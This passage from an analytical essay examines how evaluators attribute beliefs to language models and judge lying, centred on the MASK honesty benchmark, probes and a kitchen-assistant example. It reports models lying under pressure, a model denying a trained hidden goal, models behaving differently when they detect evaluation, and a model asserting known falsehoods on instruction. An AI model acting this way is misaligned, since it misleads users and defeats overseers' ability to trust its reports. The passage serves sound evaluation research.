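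Murray Shanahan, who also worked on the Gemma experiments, has long described language models as role-players. On one version of this view, a model can produce any number of characters, but neither the model nor its characters have beliefs in the ordinary sense. His *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what selfhood could mean for such a system, and Beckmann and Butlin read him as suggesting that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that role-play usually requires someone to play the role. An actor who plays Hamlet has his own beliefs about Denmark. If a language model also has beliefs separate from its characters' beliefs, those are the ones we wanted to identify; otherwise, the comparison with an actor explains less than it seems to.

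How many beliefs we count depends on what we take the believer to be. Suppose the kitchen assistant answers 350 in two separate conversations. If believers are threads or instances, there are two beliefs with the same content, much as two cooks may each believe that cakes bake at 350°F. If the believer is a persona that spans conversations, there may be just one belief. If the assistant instead answers 450 in one of the conversations, that counts as a believer contradicting itself only if the believer is the persona.

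### From a test to real use

Before release, a company may ask its assistant whether it would ever set an oven hotter than a recipe calls for, and the assistant may say no. Whether the assistant keeps that commitment in use depends partly on how closely the test context resembles the product context.

A test that leaves out a product's usual instructions could miss a belief that matters in the product. The experiment with Qwen3 suggests that merely telling a model its name can determine whether it acts on a claim.

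Real conversations can also be much longer than tests. When Geng and colleagues had other models try to persuade GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in the two models' stated positions came in the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test could therefore detect most of the change in stated positions and still underestimate the change in actions. Researchers usually test personas in a single exchange. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice as unlike real use, and tested personas in dialogues of more than a hundred rounds.

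A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Lampinen and colleagues added a message to the end of the chakra conversation telling the model that it had been "undergoing evaluation" and asking it to review its answers. A scripted reply then criticised those answers. The truth readings for chakras moved partway back towards the facts, and the readings for generic facts became less clear. The criticism alone might have had this effect, which the researchers could have checked by asking for the same review without mentioning an evaluation.

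None of these experiments compares what a model promised in a test with what it later did in a real product. They do give reasons to expect some differences, but a difference wouldn't necessarily mean that the assistant lied. It might have changed its view during a long conversation with a persuasive user. To check, the company could recreate such a conversation, stop it just before the assistant programs the oven, and run two copies from that point. It could ask one copy about its commitment and let the other write the code, much as Smolin and Wilder collected several responses after the same piece of reasoning. If the first copy repeats the commitment and the second breaks it, a change of view during the conversation can't easily explain the mismatch.

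## What an evaluator may count as one belief

An evaluator who compares two copies of the assistant needs a rule for when different answers count as one belief. MASK, a widely used honesty test, has an explicit rule. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed it to separate honesty from accuracy (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). A model that says cakes bake at 450°F is inaccurate but honest if it believes this, and is lying if it believes the temperature is 350°F but says 450°F to please a customer.

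### Five answers and one statement

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a single proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The procedure for most of them is:

1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to misstate the proposition, and record its statement, *S*.
2. In separate conversations, with only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", ask one direct question about the proposition three times.
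3. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, also ask two related questions.
4. Have another language model, the judge, work out which value of the proposition each reply supports, if any.
5. If the replies from the neutral conversations agree, treat their shared value as the model's belief, *B*. The model lied if *S* differs from *B*.

Scale Labs' *MASK* gives the example of asking whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. A related question might be whether the species is extinct.

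Asking the same question three times tests whether an answer stays the same despite the randomness in how models generate text, but not whether it stays the same when the question is reworded. The related questions test more than this, but MASK doesn't use them for numerical propositions. The kitchen assistant would therefore count as believing that cakes bake at 350°F if it gave that figure all three times for one wording, even if it gave different figures for other wordings.

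In about a quarter of the examples, the researchers state the relevant fact in the prompt and assume that the model believes it, instead of eliciting a belief.

The automated judge is another source of error. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the judge's 86.4 per cent of the time.

### When the answers conflict

If a model's neutral answers conflict, MASK records "no belief" and never counts the example as a lie. This follows from the definition, since a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But the main honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model did *not* lie, so missing beliefs raise the score, as do evasive replies. The table gives some of the original results as percentages:

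| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest honesty score of all the models tested but the smallest share of honest answers. In most cases it had no clear belief or made no clear statement, so the score alone would wrongly suggest that the model was unusually honest.

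This also affects the benchmark's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. The rank correlation was about −0.6, but it was weaker, though still negative, when Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief.

Whether the assistant counts as having a belief at all also depends on a setting. *MASK*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, describes a "tolerant" rule and a "strict" one. If the assistant answers 350 twice and gives an unclear reply the third time, it can still count as having a belief under the tolerant rule, and saying 450 under pressure is then a lie. Under the strict rule, the unclear reply means it has no belief, so the same statement can't be a lie.

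MASK requires a belief to stay consistent across repeated prompts, but normally records the model's statement under pressure only once. When the researchers repeated each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63 per cent of examples, up from 44.5 per cent with a single attempt.

Some newer models score much higher. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the claim fairly harmless. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the newer models tested still fit the original trend, but two were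 far more honest than their computing power would predict.

### What the verdict "lied" assumes

Like many tests of deception, MASK assumes that the model still held the belief *B*, found in one context, when it said *S* in another. To support this assumption, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that were obviously fictional or that offered new evidence, which might change the model's belief.

Smith and colleagues doubt that this was enough. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and it interspersed the dialogue with descriptions of its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze. The reply reads like fiction, but MASK would count it as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it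 often suggested an AI safety researcher.

Smith and colleagues compared this with telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and they think its belief about its identity had really changed. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the claim once they said it could stop role-playing. The same sentence nearly always ended the role-playing in MASK prompts.

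An evaluator could add this sentence to any test of honesty. If the model keeps its claim, it may have changed its mind, and if it returns to its earlier answer, it probably hadn't changed its mind but could have been either lying or acting. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its previous reply, and its admissions matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. This check doesn't distinguish lying from acting either, because a novelist will also admit that a character's lines were untrue.

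Pressure can change a belief without any role-play. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi (2026) challenged four models on twelve claims about health, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. Clearly false claims persuaded almost none of the models. In the two models whose internals Qi examined, how easily the model was persuaded was associated with measures of internal uncertainty. So if a pressure prompt quotes an expert on something the model is unsure about, the evaluator shouldn't assume the model still holds its earlier belief.

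The verdict also depends on which proposition the evaluator chose. In another MASK example, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they know of any rodents. The model said yes, then made up a reassurance that the problem was nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK marked this as honest because the model had truthfully said that the staff knew about the rodents.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define belief relative to a context from the start. They write Bel<sub>M</sub>(*s* | *C*) for "model M believes *s* in context *C*", and accept any of three grounds for saying so:

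- *C* contains clear evidence for *s*, such as the result of a search.
- *C* contains pressure that should lead a model with M's training to deny *s*, and M affirms *s* when the evaluator removes that pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- M did well in training that it could not have done well in without taking *s* to be true.

The requirement to change as little as possible improves on MASK, which replaces the whole conversation with a neutral one. Suppose the kitchen assistant says 450 in a long chat whose instructions include "The owner will be furious if you contradict his recipe". The evaluator would delete that sentence, keep everything else and ask again. If the assistant now says 350, the rest of the chat hadn't changed its belief. The deleted sentence might have, but the owner's anger is a poor reason to change a belief about baking temperature, so it is more likely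 that the assistant was lying when it said 450.

### How a pooled score can hide a change of context

In an invented example, a company writes 20 paraphrases of the question about cakes and asks the assistant each one in five contexts: an empty conversation, a chat about recipes, a school quiz, a customer's complaint and a session spent programming ovens. In each of the first four contexts, 19 of the 20 answers are 350, but in the oven-programming session only 6 are.

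The total is 4 × 19 + 6 = 82 answers out of 100, so the company could report that the assistant gives the right temperature 82 per cent of the time. But the rate is 95 per cent in four of the contexts and 30 per cent in the fifth.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, so the assistant's commitment to 350 depends on the context. If the assistant had an 82 per cent probability of answering 350 in every context, we would expect about 16 such answers out of 20 in each. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation would be √(20 × 0.82 × 0.18), or about 1.7, so a result of 6 would be about six standard deviations below the expected number.

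The pooled figure also depends on how the company mixes the contexts. If half of all real questions came up during oven programming, the expected rate would be (95 + 30)/2 = 62.5 per cent, even though the assistant would be the same.

The company should also look at the 14 other answers from the fifth context. If they are all 450, the assistant leans towards a different answer in that context, but if they are scattered between 300 and 500, it has no settled answer there. If the single failure in each of the first four contexts always comes from the same paraphrase, that paraphrase may differ slightly in meaning from the others.

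If the company followed MASK's method, it would elicit the assistant's belief in the empty conversation, treat the answers about ovens as its statements, and count most of them as lies. But the assistant might have changed its belief or be playing a role, as with the flipped readings in long conversations. A more accurate report would give the rate for each context and not say that the assistant lied until there was evidence about what it believed while programming ovens.

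### When outputs and internal readings disagree

Probes seem to offer that evidence because they can read a model's activations as it makes a statement. The model may appear to be lying if it asserts a statement that the probe classifies as false.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) examined mismatches between a model's output and a probe of its internal state in the models of its time, and found few cases of deception. Some mismatches were confabulation, in which a model asserts something without a firm internal basis. Others came from what the paper calls heterogeneity, in which the output and the probe are each more reliable on different questions. Most of the disagreement seemed to arise because the output and the probe relied on different pathways through the network.

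Recent models still confabulate. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is a fault in how the model reports its confidence, and explaining it doesn't require assuming a second, contrary belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide a clearer case of deception. They studied two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Training had given one model this goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other model's denial was true. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could have told from the text which denial was the lie. A probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and only 3 per cent of the true ones.

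The researchers trained this probe on about 153,000 conversations, and in most of them the text itself showed whether a statement contradicted the facts. The probe therefore learned to detect falsehoods in general. Its success with hidden goals is good evidence that such falsehoods have something in common inside the model, but weaker evidence about any particular belief. The probe scores whether a statement is a knowing falsehood and doesn't show what the model believes instead, much as a truth direction doesn't show which claim the model accepts.

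If a model's answer does not match a probe's reading of its internal state, the model could be lying or unsure, or the probe and the answer could draw on different information. To tell these apart, the evaluator can check whether the reading stays the same across paraphrases and whether it predicts what the model does when the model has no reason to mislead.

### Asserting and reading aloud

A lie also has to be an assertion. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" has said something false without lying. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This is because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Someone who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet can sensibly add that they don't believe it, because they aren't asserting it.

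In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve language models recognise the difference. They described a character, Robin, saying such a sentence and asked whether it made sense. On average, having Robin read from a worksheet raised the models' acceptance by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points, respectively.

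The models didn't apply this distinction consistently. In one scenario, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, rather than "It is safe, but I don't believe it". But when Zheng and colleagues gave them the second sentence and asked who might have said it, many picked the same Robin. In their written reasoning, the models often cited Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and weren't working out what a speaker must believe.

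This means a capable model can probably explain the difference between asserting a claim and reciting it, which is useful when an evaluator asks a model whether it meant what it said in a role. But all the questions were about Robin, and a model might classify her words correctly and still misdescribe its own. An evaluator would therefore still need to check a model's claim that it was only playing a character.

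### What each purpose requires

An evaluator who only wants to predict answers needs a disposition that is stable in the relevant contexts. In the invented example, the company would need to test the assistant while it programs ovens if customers will use it that way. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether one state or twenty produce the answers, so even a Blockhead could meet the requirement.

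The contexts have to match closely, because a score from one setting may not predict behaviour in another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared twelve models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, where winning depends on deceiving the other players, and found no significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and winning also takes skill, but the result does not support using MASK scores to predict deception in longer interactions.

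A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, so we can't simply correct the scores for it.

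An evaluator judging honesty can work with a less stable belief than one predicting behavior, but must identify it more precisely. The stricter standard for lying depends on what the model believes when it makes the assertion. If a user tells the assistant that her oven runs 25 degrees hot, and the assistant denies it two messages later to avoid blame, it has lied about something it believed for only a few minutes. Even if the model's answers agree closely across unrelated contexts, the evaluator still needs to show that the content and the believer are the same in both messages, and needs a reason to think the belief lasted from the first message to the denial.

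Correcting an error everywhere is the most demanding purpose. If the assistant's answers, recipes and oven code all use 450°F, a developer would want to fix them all with one change. That requires a common cause that the developer can change on its own. The experiments with edited and implanted facts showed that a correction can work on every paraphrase and still leave other uses of the fact unchanged.

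Making a model more honest also does not correct its errors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent by altering its activations as it generated text. If that method made the kitchen assistant perfectly honest, the assistant would tell every customer to bake at 450°F, because it mistakenly believes that temperature is correct.

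### Whether behaviour is enough

Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view, on which an internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. They also point out that behaviour may settle little about a belief's exact content. For example, someone who has forgotten a keycard might say it is at home, which doesn't settle whether they believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. There may be no further fact about which of these they believe, and if so, it would be a mistake to look for a single inner sentence that states the belief.

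A behavioural standard is also practical, because evaluators can apply it to models whose internals they can't access. Even researchers who use internal readings usually have to check them against something else, such as the model's answers in a neutral context or how it was trained.

The two identical denials are the best reply to the behavioural standard. Anyone who judged them by the text would have to give both the same verdict, and would be wrong about one of them. The models would act differently elsewhere, since only one would pursue the goal, and a defender of the standard can point to this. But the difference helps the evaluator only if some test reveals it, and a model that hid its goal whenever it might be under test would pass every test.

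Internal evidence also helps predict the assistant's answers in untested contexts. If one state produces its answers in every context tested, and researchers know what activates that state, they have a reason to expect the same answer in a new context. They have less reason to expect it if separate mechanisms produce the matching answers, because the new context might activate a mechanism that produces a different one.

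But a system can follow a reliable pattern without having a separate state for it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although the program may contain nothing that represents them. Each attack may just result from the program's search for good moves.

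The same could be true of an assistant that used 350°F in thousands of varied answers, recipes and oven programs, but in which researchers found no single state behind those uses. It would be odd for the company to tell its customers that the assistant doesn't know the right oven temperature. But if that temperature ever changed, the company should expect to have to correct the assistant in more than one place.
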